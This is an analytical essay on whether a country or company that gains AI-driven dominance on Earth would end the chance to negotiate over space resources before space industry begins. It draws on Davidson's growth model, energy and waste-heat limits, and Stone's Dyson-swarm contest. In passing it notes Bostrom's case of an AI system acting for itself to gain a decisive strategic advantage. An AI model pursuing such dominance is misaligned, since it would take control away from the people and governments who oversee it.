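# Whether Dominance on Earth Would End the Chance to Negotiate over Space Before Space Industry Begins

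## The question and the background it needs

Several writers on advanced artificial intelligence expect very capable AI to arrive some years before large-scale industry in space. They hope that governments will use the years in between to agree who may own what beyond Earth. That hope depends on more than one party still having bargaining power then. The literature is small and recent, and much of it is openly speculative, since nobody has yet built the kinds of AI systems or space factories it discusses.

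Suppose that one country develops AI systems that outperform human researchers, and that within a few years, before any factory runs in space, its economy and armed forces are so far ahead that no alliance of rivals could resist anything it chose to do. Ten years later, its machines begin to mine the asteroids and build solar collectors from the metal. The other countries have had a decade to negotiate, but with a country that did not need their consent. Do they have any say over the asteroids and the Sun's energy?

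The question matters because space offers far more energy than Earth does. Earth's radius (R) is about 6,371 km and its distance from the Sun (d) is about 149.6 million km, so it intercepts R²/4d² of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a gain in energy of around a billionfold could let one country or company outgrow all others without fighting anyone.

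### Dominance, leverage and the time to negotiate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. The term describes what an actor could do, so a government with such a lead would still have the advantage even if it left its neighbours alone for a century. The actor may be a country, a bloc or a company, and Bostrom also considered an AI system acting for itself.

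Leverage is what a party can do if the talks fail. In Forethought's example, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan now hold essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and rivals would need years to replace their factories and equipment. These countries could withhold something that a leading AI power needs. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI takes over so much research that technical progress speeds up sharply.

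A simple example shows how leverage sets the terms of a deal. Suppose two countries are dividing space resources worth 100 units. If the talks fail they will fight, and the stronger side expects to win 60 units but lose the equivalent of 10 in the fighting. It should accept any deal that gives it more than 50, so the weaker side can hope for as much as 50. If the stronger side instead expects to win 99 units and lose 1, it should refuse anything below 98, and the weaker side can hope for 2 at most. A deal is still possible in the second case, but it would give the weaker country almost nothing.

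The negotiation window is the period in which several parties still have enough leverage to shape the rules on space resources. Uncertainty about who will win the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) helps keep it open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, makes this argument under the name "veil of ignorance". Before either has won, the United States and China could in principle bind themselves to share the proceeds and respect each other's sovereignty. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The winner would no longer have this reason to share.

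The preference for the guarantee depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a country values its share of the future at the square root of that share. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning everything, it values the gamble at 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 and a certain fifth at √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Its rival, with a four-in-five chance, values the gamble at 0.80 and a certain four-fifths at √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Both do better by signing. Once the rival has won, it does better by refusing, because it values keeping everything at 1 and four-fifths at only 0.89. A government that valued every extra asteroid as much as the one before would gain nothing from signing even in advance, so the argument assumes that governments value additional resources less as they acquire more.

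### Three dates

Three dates help to keep the dispute in order:

- Date A is when one actor becomes dominant on Earth, in the sense that it holds a decisive strategic advantage.
- Date B is when self-sustaining industry starts in space. Machines off Earth then make more machines from local material and sunlight, with little human labour and no regular supplies from home.
- Date C is when nobody else can any longer undo one actor's hold on space.

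Present space activity falls well short of date B. More than 10,000 satellites operate in low Earth orbit, but all were launched from Earth. A Moon base that depended on supplies from Earth would not mark date B either.

The definitions do not fix the order of the dates. Date A may never come if rivals keep pace, and date C may never come if several powers settle in space side by side. The actor that reaches date C need not be the one that reached date A. Each date marks a point in a gradual process, and date A in particular may be hard to recognise, so a weaker country may find out that it has lost its leverage only when it tries to use it.

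### Why industry in space should come later than capable AI

AI research runs largely on computers that already exist, and a better program can spread to all of them at once, but physical industry has no equivalent shortcut. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed progress most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Mining and manufacturing in vacuum and low gravity fall largely in the slower group.

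Launch cost is the most familiar obstacle to space industry, and the one that has shrunk most. According to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the cost of lifting a kilogram into space fell from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX aims for about $10. The researcher Avi Parrack said in an interview for Forethought that the case for orbital data centres (banks of computers that run on near-constant sunlight) depends on a price near $100 or below, which SpaceX's Starship rocket would have to deliver. Lifting a hypothetical first factory of 1,000 tonnes would cost $1.5 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, $100 million at $100 and $10 million at $10, all of which a rich state could afford.

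The remaining obstacles have less to do with money. A craft reaches the Moon in days but needs months or years to reach most asteroids, so each failed design means a long wait before the next attempt. The biggest obstacle is that nobody has yet built a machine that can mine an asteroid and make copies of itself from the ore. Even on Earth, MacAskill and his co-author expect industrial growth to start fairly gradually, because humans will have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. After that, they think industrial output could double every few years or even months. How many years all this puts between dates A and B is a separate and contested question.

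For people who worry about a scramble for space, the delay looked like an opportunity. Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI would not necessarily shorten the process much, since governments and their schedules set the pace. Forethought therefore wants to put off large-scale extraction and settlement, and suggests several forms that a restriction might take:

- outright bans on owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources;
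- a requirement of multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses them;
- temporary rules, or conditional rules that take effect once an intelligence explosion has begun or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

Time gained this way would also let governments take advice from much better AI before making irreversible choices. Little of this bargaining has started. Forethought attributes this to the relevant parties not taking such proposals seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

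### The challenge to the plan

The objection to relying on the delay has a short form:

1. Parties can bargain over space only while each of them has leverage.
2. At date A, everyone except the dominant actor loses that leverage.
3. Date A may come before date B.
4. Therefore, if it does, the time between date A and date B gives no time to bargain, however long it lasts.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than it may appear, because it doesn't rule out negotiation before date A. If the conclusion is right, governments have misread their deadline, which falls when one actor becomes dominant, perhaps many years before the first factory opens in space. The conditional rules in the list above show why this matters. A rule that takes effect when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's would start to bind only after date B, when it might be impossible to hold the dominant country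 to it. A rule that takes effect at the start of an intelligence explosion would probably bind while rivals could still object to a breach.

The claim that date A may come early rests on a view about how superintelligence would change the balance of power. Forethought holds that it "plausibly confers a decisive strategic advantage", if only because superintelligent labour would quickly make up more than 99% of the economy. "Plausibly" is the right strength, since no economy has gone through such a change.

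The claim that leverage ends at date A is harder to assess, because its truth depends on how strictly one reads "dominant". On Bostrom's reading, the claim is nearly true by definition, because an actor that could dominate the whole world has no rival able to stop it. The open question is then whether anyone would reach that position before space industry begins. If dominance instead means something like producing nine-tenths of world output, date A becomes much more likely, but a rival with a surviving nuclear arsenal might keep considerable leverage after it. An argument that uses the loose sense to show that date A is likely and the strict sense to show that leverage ends there would be invalid.

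A dominant actor might also choose to share. Forethought considers the possibility that whoever controls superintelligence hands power back to others, for instance by publishing the models or passing them to elected leaders, but notes that this would still be the controlling project's own decision. Whether other countries received a share of space would then depend on the dominant actor's preferences and internal politics.

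### The law in late 2026

The basic text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union drew up with their allies when they were the only two countries able to launch into space. It has 118 state parties (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*). Under Article I, states must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of space or anything in it, whether a state claims sovereignty over a place, uses it, occupies it or tries some other method. Governments are also responsible for what their private companies do in space.

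The main dispute is over whether extracted material can be owned. In 2015 the United States passed a law that gives its companies rights to the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since adopted laws of their own. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched during Donald Trump's first presidency, take the same view. Their signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Defenders of this view often point out that no state owns the high seas, yet fishing crews may sell what they catch there. The Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, objects that extraction implies ownership or licensing rights, while the treaty forbids appropriation "by means of use". It adds that if two countries wanted the same part of an asteroid, there would be no clear legal basis for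 deciding between them.

Under the American reading, a country could respect the ban on territorial claims and still use up one asteroid after another, because the treaty sets no limit on quantity. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan expect the nations that arrive first to take the best sites, because the treaty's rules against harmful interference would push latecomers towards places and activities that do not disturb existing operations. A dominant country might therefore take most of what it wanted in the Solar System without clearly breaking the law.

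Enforcement depends on other states. Barentine and Venkatesan find that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no definitive way to settle disputes, but they still regard it as the best option available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and a co-author, gives law a more modest role, arguing that if seizing space resources plainly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Law that works this way depends on the leverage of the countries that might intervene, so it loses much of its force at date A.

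Agreement among the leading powers is already limited. The largest space powers never joined the 1979 Moon Agreement, which contained more demanding rules on natural resources. More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, but China and Russia have not, and they have announced a joint lunar programme with its own governance framework. The Wolf Amendment, a 2011 US law, bars NASA from cooperating with bodies tied to the Chinese government, so the agency had little choice but to exclude China. The United States, China and Russia all have seats on the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which runs a working group on the law of space resources, but 80,000 Hours describes the group's progress as slow.

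## The case that dominance on Earth settles the matter first

Slow talks over space would do less harm if the balance of power on Earth stayed roughly as it is, but some writers on AI doubt that it will. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expressed this view in a comment on an online essay by Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance. Stone had described a contest in stages, first for control of Earth and then for control of the Sun's energy. Davidson guessed that Earth's economy can still grow by so many orders of magnitude that a country whose growth kept speeding up would gain a decisive strategic advantage "without even going to space". He thought that if this is right, "which it might not be", it is unclear that the contest over the Sun would add much.

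The guess combines the economic claim that an early lead should keep widening with the physical claim that Earth has room for it to widen far enough. A separate military argument could support the same conclusion without either claim.

### Why a lead might widen

Davidson made the economic case, which he calls the Superexponential Growth Argument, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post whose conclusions he says he holds lightly. Countries have typically doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large. In superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. If bigger economies reach the higher rates sooner, they pull away from smaller ones.

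Growth might speed up in this way because the supply of human workers would no longer limit it. A country can build more factories today, but it can't build more workers to staff them. If AI did all human work, with robots for the physical part, a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output in turn. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why growth might then accelerate about tenfold. The first is that an expandable AI workforce would restore increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input would more than double output. Twice the machines, materials and labour would produce twice as much with the same methods, but a doubled workforce would also include twice as many researchers, whose discoveries would raise the productivity of everything else.

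The research half of this loop matters a great deal, because without it the leader's output would stay a fixed multiple of its rival's. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast an economy could copy itself if robots and computers replaced all the workers but technology did not improve. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With the production methods of 2017, physical output could double about once a year. A country that started two years early would have four times the output of its rival, and the ratio would stay at four for as long as both kept doubling at that rate.

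The economists Trammell and Korinek make a similar distinction. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about by itself. Binder considers his assumption of frozen technology conservative and expects AI to transform production within a few doublings. A lead would keep widening only with that further progress.

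### The formula and an example

Davidson draws his growth curves from the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly size increases growth. The equation assumes that the growth rate, kY, is proportional to output (dY/dt = kY²), so a country's growth rate doubles when its output doubles. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator approaches zero and output approaches infinity. No real economy can do that, so the equation can describe only the growth before some limit is reached. A country with a larger starting output reaches that limit sooner.

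Suppose that two blocs produce 60 and 40 units, have the same k, and exchange neither goods nor technology. If k is 1/600, the larger bloc's output diverges at year 10 and the smaller bloc's at year 15. The figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not Davidson's figures or a forecast.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
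| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. Halfway through the decade, the larger bloc has gained only seven points and the smaller bloc's economy has grown by half, so a government in the smaller bloc might see little cause for alarm. The smaller bloc's economy never shrinks and has almost tripled by year 9.9, but by then the larger bloc takes only 18 days to double its output.

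The argument doesn't need output to keep doubling every 18 days, which no real economy would do for long. Both blocs follow the same growth curve, with the smaller one always five years behind, so it reaches 60 units in year 5. Davidson uses this constant delay to show how fast growth must be for a leader to pull far ahead. In his example, one country's economy starts 50% larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the laggard, or more than 99% of their joint output.

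By the same method, if acceleration in the 60/40 example stops once output doubles every year, a five-year lead becomes an output ratio of 32 to 1, and the larger bloc ends with 97% of output. If it stops at a doubling every two years, the ratio is less than 6 to 1 and the share is 85%. So the result depends on how long the lead is compared with the shortest doubling time that technology allows. Davidson thinks that time could fall to weeks. He also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the lead barely widens.

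### Why the leader needs more than half

The two blocs in the example don't trade, but real countries do, and trade lets a small economy draw on its partners' machines, materials and skills. Davidson therefore assumes that bigger trading blocs, rather than bigger countries, grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained the new technology at once, and the United States stopped trading while the rest of the world kept trading among themselves, the rest of the world would outgrow it. The United States would gain little by threatening to stop trading, because its share of world output would shrink towards zero.

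A country or bloc with more than half of world output could make this threat itself. With 51%, it could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. The threat alone would let it refuse any deal that eroded its lead. The other countries would still gain from trade, but they would have lost most of their leverage over the terms.

Davidson argues that one country might come to produce more than half of world output by pointing to Britain, whose share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying the American share by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's instead. That ratio is now about 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of world output. China's ratio, now 1 to 4, would become 8 to 4, giving it two-thirds.

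The comparison with Britain is weak support for a figure as high as 70%. It covers four centuries, much of them before the Industrial Revolution, and by the end Britain produced less than a tenth of world output. But a gain far smaller than eightfold would be enough for the argument. The United States would pass half of world output if the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose a little more than threefold. A group of allies might need no gain at all. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5%, though they would lose their majority if any one of them left, even Australia with 1.5%.

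### What cutting off trade would cost

No country makes everything that growth requires. For example, if the United States were cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would reduce output and supposes, for illustration, that every country's output falls to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards.

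How much the loss mattered would depend on how fast output grew. Recovering from a threefold fall takes about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if output doubles every year and seven weeks if it doubles every month. Davidson argues that a government might accept a short setback in return for lasting economic dominance. He finds a gradual separation more plausible than a sudden one, and in that case the leader's output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly than it could have. The leader might also avoid the loss altogether by using the threat of separation to obtain a trade deal that preserved its lead.

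The assumption of equal losses favours the leader. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, and the break cuts the leader's output to a third but the others' only to a half, because they keep most of the specialised suppliers. Each side then has 20 units, and the leader has lost its majority. A leader that started with 70 units would still have about 61% of world output after the same proportional losses. So lack of self-sufficiency is a serious obstacle for a leader with just over half of world output and a smaller one for a leader near 70%.

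Davidson thinks that the leading AI country, the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is most uncertain about whether it could stop the spread.

### Whether a company could do it

A company could also be in the lead at Date A. Davidson considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it almost all of the world's thinking labour once AI did most of the thinking. It would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

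That second step is very demanding. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. If the company acquired $1 trillion of self-copying machinery and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, the machinery would need to double every month to exceed that stock, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, as Binder calculates, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling unlikely. He later added a note that the company's AI might by then be much stronger than he had assumed, which made the outcome more plausible to him. The company's government would also have strong national security reasons to step in.

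A company does have one advantage over a country. It can refuse sales that would give away its technology, whereas hundreds of competing American firms would each want the revenue.

### How much room Earth has

Available energy offers a rough check on Davidson's claim that Earth has room for many orders of magnitude of growth. Every physical process uses energy, so the energy supply sets some limit on how far an economy on Earth could expand.

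The physicist Tom Murphy puts present human energy use at about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). Satellites measure about 1,361 watts of sunlight on each square metre that faces the Sun at Earth's distance, which comes to about 173,500 terawatts over the whole disc that Earth presents to the Sun. That is about 9,600 times present energy use, or about 13 doublings. Murphy projects that if energy use kept growing tenfold every century, it would pass the total sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years. Those four tenfold increases also make about 13 doublings.

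Nobody could use all of that light. Some of it bounces straight back into space, as Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* describes, and wild plants and farms depend on some of the rest. Shulman (2020) claims in *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations* that solar power on Earth could yield about a thousand times present energy use, or ten doublings. That looks like an upper limit, because only roughly half of the incoming sunlight reaches the surface, and panels that turned a fifth of that half into electricity would have to cover almost the whole planet, including the oceans, to reach a thousandfold. The same panels on all the land but none of the sea would supply about 280 times present use, or eight doublings.

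Nuclear power needs much less land, but its heat is a problem. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space, according to the blog Do the Math. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) treats this waste heat as a limit on how much energy a civilisation can use before its planet stops being habitable. Fusion and fossil fuels add new heat, whereas sunlight is already part of the planet's balance, according to DSHR's Blog (2026), which discusses work by Nachtrieb and Smith on the limits to AI data centres. Solar panels therefore add little heat, except where they are darker than the ground they cover.

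If governments capped this new heat at 1% of incoming sunlight, they would allow 1,735 terawatts, which is 96 times present energy use, or six to seven doublings. Spread over the globe, that is about 3.4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Reaching even the 1% limit would therefore have severe effects, and how much warming to accept would be a political choice.

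| Limit | Terawatts | Multiple of present use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,500 | 9,600 | 13.2 |
| Solar power, as Shulman estimates it | 18,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Panels on all land, 20% efficient | 5,000 | 280 | 8.1 |
| Waste heat at 1% of sunlight | 1,735 | 96 | 6.6 |

So Earth has room for between two and four orders of magnitude of growth, depending on the limit. In the 60/40 example, the larger bloc reaches 98% when the two blocs together produce 61 times what they did at the start, which is 5.9 doublings. If energy use rose in step with output, this would fall just under the lowest limit in the table. If acceleration stops at annual doubling, joint output has doubled 7.1 times when the lead reaches its full 32 to 1, which exceeds the 1% cap but stays within what panels on land could supply. Davidson's guess fits within Earth's limits, but with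 less room to spare than "so many orders of magnitude" suggests.

Output could, however, grow faster or slower than energy use. Better software, medicines and designs add to output with little extra energy, and rich countries have for decades been getting more output from each unit of energy. In a self-copying industrial economy, output per unit of energy would fall at first, because such an economy consists mostly of machinery, materials and power plants. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, since an industrial explosion would upset the prices that any conversion relies on. In his view, military power depends on how much a country builds, not on its dollar price. If so, the energy limits matter more for the balance of power than for GDP.

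A leader that kept within its own borders would also reach these limits long before the world as a whole. The United States covers about 2% of Earth's surface, and solar panels over all of it would supply roughly 19 times the energy the whole world uses now, or about four doublings. To grow further, the leader would have to turn to nuclear power or to panels at sea. Its waste heat would spread to other countries, giving them a direct reason to object to its growth.

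Minerals look like less of a constraint. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so ores could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is his one exception. Doing without fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to closer to two. In a July 2026 interview for Forethought, he again argued that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. At one to two years per doubling, growth would reach the 1% cap in 7 to 13 years. Growth on Earth would then have to slow, and rivals might begin to catch up. Davidson's argument about seizing resources in space starts from that point.

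### The military route

Davidson deliberately leaves military force out of his argument, although he calls it an obvious way to reach a decisive advantage. If AI speeds up weapons research enough, a country could gain overwhelming military strength without much economic growth and with only a modest share of world output.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It illustrates the pace by imagining the last century, which produced radar, stealth aircraft, reconnaissance satellites and the atomic bomb, happening ten times as fast. The first nuclear test would then come about 200 days after the discovery of fission. At that pace, a country with a two-year lead would be ahead by twenty years of ordinary progress, the gap between the biplanes of 1925 and the aircraft and atomic bombs of 1945.

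Better weapons are of little use until a country has enough of them. Binder expects a country with automated industry to build more weapons of every type than its rivals could, and to need ever fewer people to make or operate them. A small state with such industry could therefore outgun a populous one without it. A two-year head start would result in fourfold production, but this would still fall well short of Bostrom's standard, because several rivals together could match it. The case for complete dominance therefore depends mainly on the quality of the new weapons.

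Governments already treat AI as a matter of military importance. Binder reports that the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 days after its release, because current models had become so good at hacking. The controls show that the government was concerned about what such systems can do, but they are not evidence that the systems can win a war.

The argument is weakest on the speed of weapons research. Engineers can design a missile interceptor on a computer, but they have to build and fire it to learn whether it works, so weapons research belongs partly with the slow, experimental fields that AI should speed up least. A government also could not test whether it could disarm every rival at once, and a mistake might be catastrophic, above all against a country with nuclear weapons. It could therefore be far ahead in the laboratory for years before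 it dared to rely on its lead.

Even so, the military route is the better argument for dominance before space industry begins. In the 60/40 example, the larger bloc reaches 90% of output only around year 9.4, when the two blocs together produce almost 11 times what they did at the start. An economy of that size could pay for substantial mining and construction in space, so space industry might already be under way before the larger bloc became economically dominant. Weapons research can advance faster than the economy. At year 5 the larger bloc still has only two-thirds of output, but if its technology is five years ahead and research is running at ten times its present speed, its lead in weapons is equivalent to fifty years of research at today's speed.

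## The case that assets in space decide lasting power

Industry in space would not face the limits on energy and waste heat that would eventually slow a leader's growth on Earth. Some writers therefore think that lasting power will go to whoever controls the Sun's energy, even if they were weaker on Earth. A more modest view is that space would preserve a lead already won on Earth. The first view implies that a country behind at date A could still win, while the second gives countries another reason to fear falling behind.

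### A contest in three stages

Jordan Stone, the astrobiologist at Imperial College London whose essay Davidson commented on, takes the bolder view. He expects up to three contests for control of the long-term future. The first is for Earth, and an actor would probably win it with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating industry, meaning robots and factories that can build more of themselves with little human labour. If nobody wins Earth, the next contest is for the Sun, which an actor would win by building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If several powers can still compete after that, the third contest is to settle the galaxy.

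Stone thinks the contest for the galaxy hardly matters, because the contest for the Sun would probably settle it. He imagines two rivals in about 2040. The first sends a self-copying spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while the second stays and builds a swarm. Without a swarm's energy, the first has to use rockets, which would be unlikely to make the trip in much less than a century, or push the craft with lasers, which the second could block. The second rival would soon have enough energy to launch probes to thousands of stars.

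Stone subjectively estimates that the contest for Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost none. In his reply to Davidson, he described the underlying question as how often, across possible futures, someone gains a decisive strategic advantage on Earth or in space. If these percentages answer that question, they imply that when no one gains such an advantage on Earth, someone almost always gains one in the contest for the Sun. That is a stronger claim than he makes in the rest of his essay, where he says only that one actor could come to dominate the Sun's energy and that nobody can predict strategies after superintelligence very well. He also told Davidson that he was open to the contest for the Sun "not mattering very much".

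In several possible futures, no one would dominate Earth. Stone mentions one in which robotics advances quickly without human-level AI, and another in which rival governments or companies each control advanced AI systems. Date B, or something close to it, could also come before date A. If human-level AI arrived nearer 2060 than 2030, a few companies might already own the asteroid mines and lunar factories that it would make far more productive.

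### How much energy a small swarm would supply

Stone's reason for thinking that a weaker power could overtake the strongest economy on Earth is the amount of energy in space. He claims that even 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. That figure does not match the Sun's output, which *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on the engineering of such projects, gives as 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. One-thousandth of that is 3.8 × 10²³ watts:

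- Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.735 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the ratio is about 2.2 million.
- People use about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, so the ratio to present energy use is about 21 billion.

Stone's figure is therefore about 320 times too high on one comparison and 30 times too low on the other. It would roughly match a complete swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into electricity, so he may have dropped a factor of a thousand.

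The correction barely weakens his argument, because a weaker power would need far less than 0.1% of a swarm. If governments on Earth held waste heat to 1% of incoming sunlight, the limit would be 1,735 terawatts. Collectors in constant sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, turning a fifth of the light into electricity, could supply that much power with an area of about 6.4 million square kilometres, roughly two-thirds of the area of the United States. If they weighed as much as iron sheet half a millimetre thick, the thickness that *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* takes from earlier work, they would need about 25 billion tonnes of material, roughly the mass of an iron asteroid just under two kilometres across.

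A complete swarm would be a much larger undertaking. Stone would build it from asteroids, which he thinks hold more than enough material. But the whole asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg. Made into sheet of that thickness and placed at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would catch only about 1.4% of the light. A full swarm would need much thinner collectors or a much closer orbit. Still, 1.4% of the Sun's output is about 30 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and an actor that controlled it would have little use for the rest.

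### What a head start is worth

A swarm could speed up its own growth, since its collectors would power the mining that supplied material for more collectors. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes such a process using material from Mercury. By Stone's account of the plan, the mining takes 31 years, and 99% of the material is extracted in the last four.

Stone concludes that a small head start could produce a very large gap. By his figures, an initial array of collectors would be about 80 times larger after four years of this feedback and about 150 times larger after five. If a country or a rich investor spent $500 million on a first array and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it. Making and launching that many collectors might take so long that the rival never caught up. Stone sees this as a first-mover advantage,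 a gain from starting earlier that latecomers cannot cheaply match.

The doubling time behind these numbers is easy to recover, because it equals the time elapsed divided by the base-2 logarithm of the growth:

| Stone's claim | Growth | Doublings | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array after four years | 80-fold | 6.3 | 7.6 months |
| Array after five years | 150-fold | 7.2 | 8.3 months |
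| 99% of material in the last four years | 100-fold | 6.6 | 7.2 months |

All three come to a doubling time of about eight months, so they are close to being one assumption and do not confirm each other. The same assumption explains his remark that an actor with 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a full one, since the remaining thousandfold growth takes ten doublings, or less than seven years. The figures also include some slowing, as the array grows only 1.9-fold between the fourth and fifth years, a doubling time of about 13 months.

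It is much less clear whether a doubling time of eight months is realistic. Stone told a critic that Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to construct a collector. He called this "essentially the doubling time" and thought it far too slow for an economy with advanced AI, which might need only days or weeks. But an array that doubled every five years could not grow 150-fold in five years. Both can be true only if each collector takes five years to build and then powers the making of many others. If arrays doubled every five years, matching a four-year head start on a $500 million project would cost about $870 million, and the first-mover advantage would almost disappear.

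Other sources give little reason for confidence in any particular figure. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a 1980 design for a self-copying interstellar probe that would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. They call their own work exploratory engineering, meaning they study what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve, and they expect self-copying machines within "the next few millennia". Stone has adapted their model to asteroids and closer orbits but has not published his version, partly because he worries about showing that swarms are easier to build than people think. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people think a great deal about how capable AI will become but rarely work out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build.

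Heat might also prevent the steep growth in the final years that the 99% figure depends on. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if machines on Mercury received all of the Sun's power and turned it into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin. At that temperature, Mercury could radiate only about three-millionths of the Sun's output, so growth that depended on the planet would stall at that level after roughly two decades. Asteroids are spread out and would cool more easily, which favours Stone's plan. But even three-millionths of the Sun's output is about 6,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

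The $500 million is Stone's "random example", and it may be far too low. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) puts the cost of settling the Solar System at $500 billion or more. It also assumes that astronauts would supervise the factories, because fully robotic ones are beyond present technology. If a first array cost $500 billion, a rival that started four years late would need $40 trillion, a tenth of Davidson's figure for the world's stock of productive capital. Catching up by spending more would then be almost impossible. But few weaker powers could afford a first array, so a high price also makes Stone's scenario of a weak country overtaking a strong one less likely.

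### If machines can copy themselves in space, they can do so on Earth

The main reply to Stone was a comment under his essay by Daniel Kokotajlo (username kokotajlod), a former OpenAI employee who writes about how AI may develop. Kokotajlo agreed that the contest will eventually move to Dyson swarms, but he thought Stone should have looked at total economic power, of which a swarm would be one part, because anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too. He expected everyone with the technology to race to expand as fast as possible. A one-year delay would be decisive, like the United States choosing not to grow for a century, so no government with the technology would accept one.

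Other writers make points that support him. *The industrial explosion* argues that the first self-copying robots may specialise in making more robots, because no other task will be worth as much. That would be as true in a factory in Ohio or Guangdong as on an asteroid. *Which occurs first* describes a bet on whether humanity will consume 17 exawatts of power, about 100 times the sunlight reaching Earth, before world output grows fivefold. A sceptic there pointed out that building a Dyson sphere would itself expand the economy far more than fivefold.

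The strength of Kokotajlo's objection depends on how fast the leader's economy on Earth grows while a rival builds in space. Suppose a weaker country starts an array that doubles in size every eight months, and the same array would have cost the leader 0.1% of its yearly output. After four years the array is 64 times larger, so matching it costs 64 times as much, but the leader's economy has also grown.

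| Leader's economy on Earth | Growth in four years | Cost of matching, as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every eight months | 64-fold | 0.1% |
| Doubles every year | 16-fold | 0.4% |
| Doubles every two years | 4-fold | 1.6% |
| Has stopped growing | none | 6.4% |

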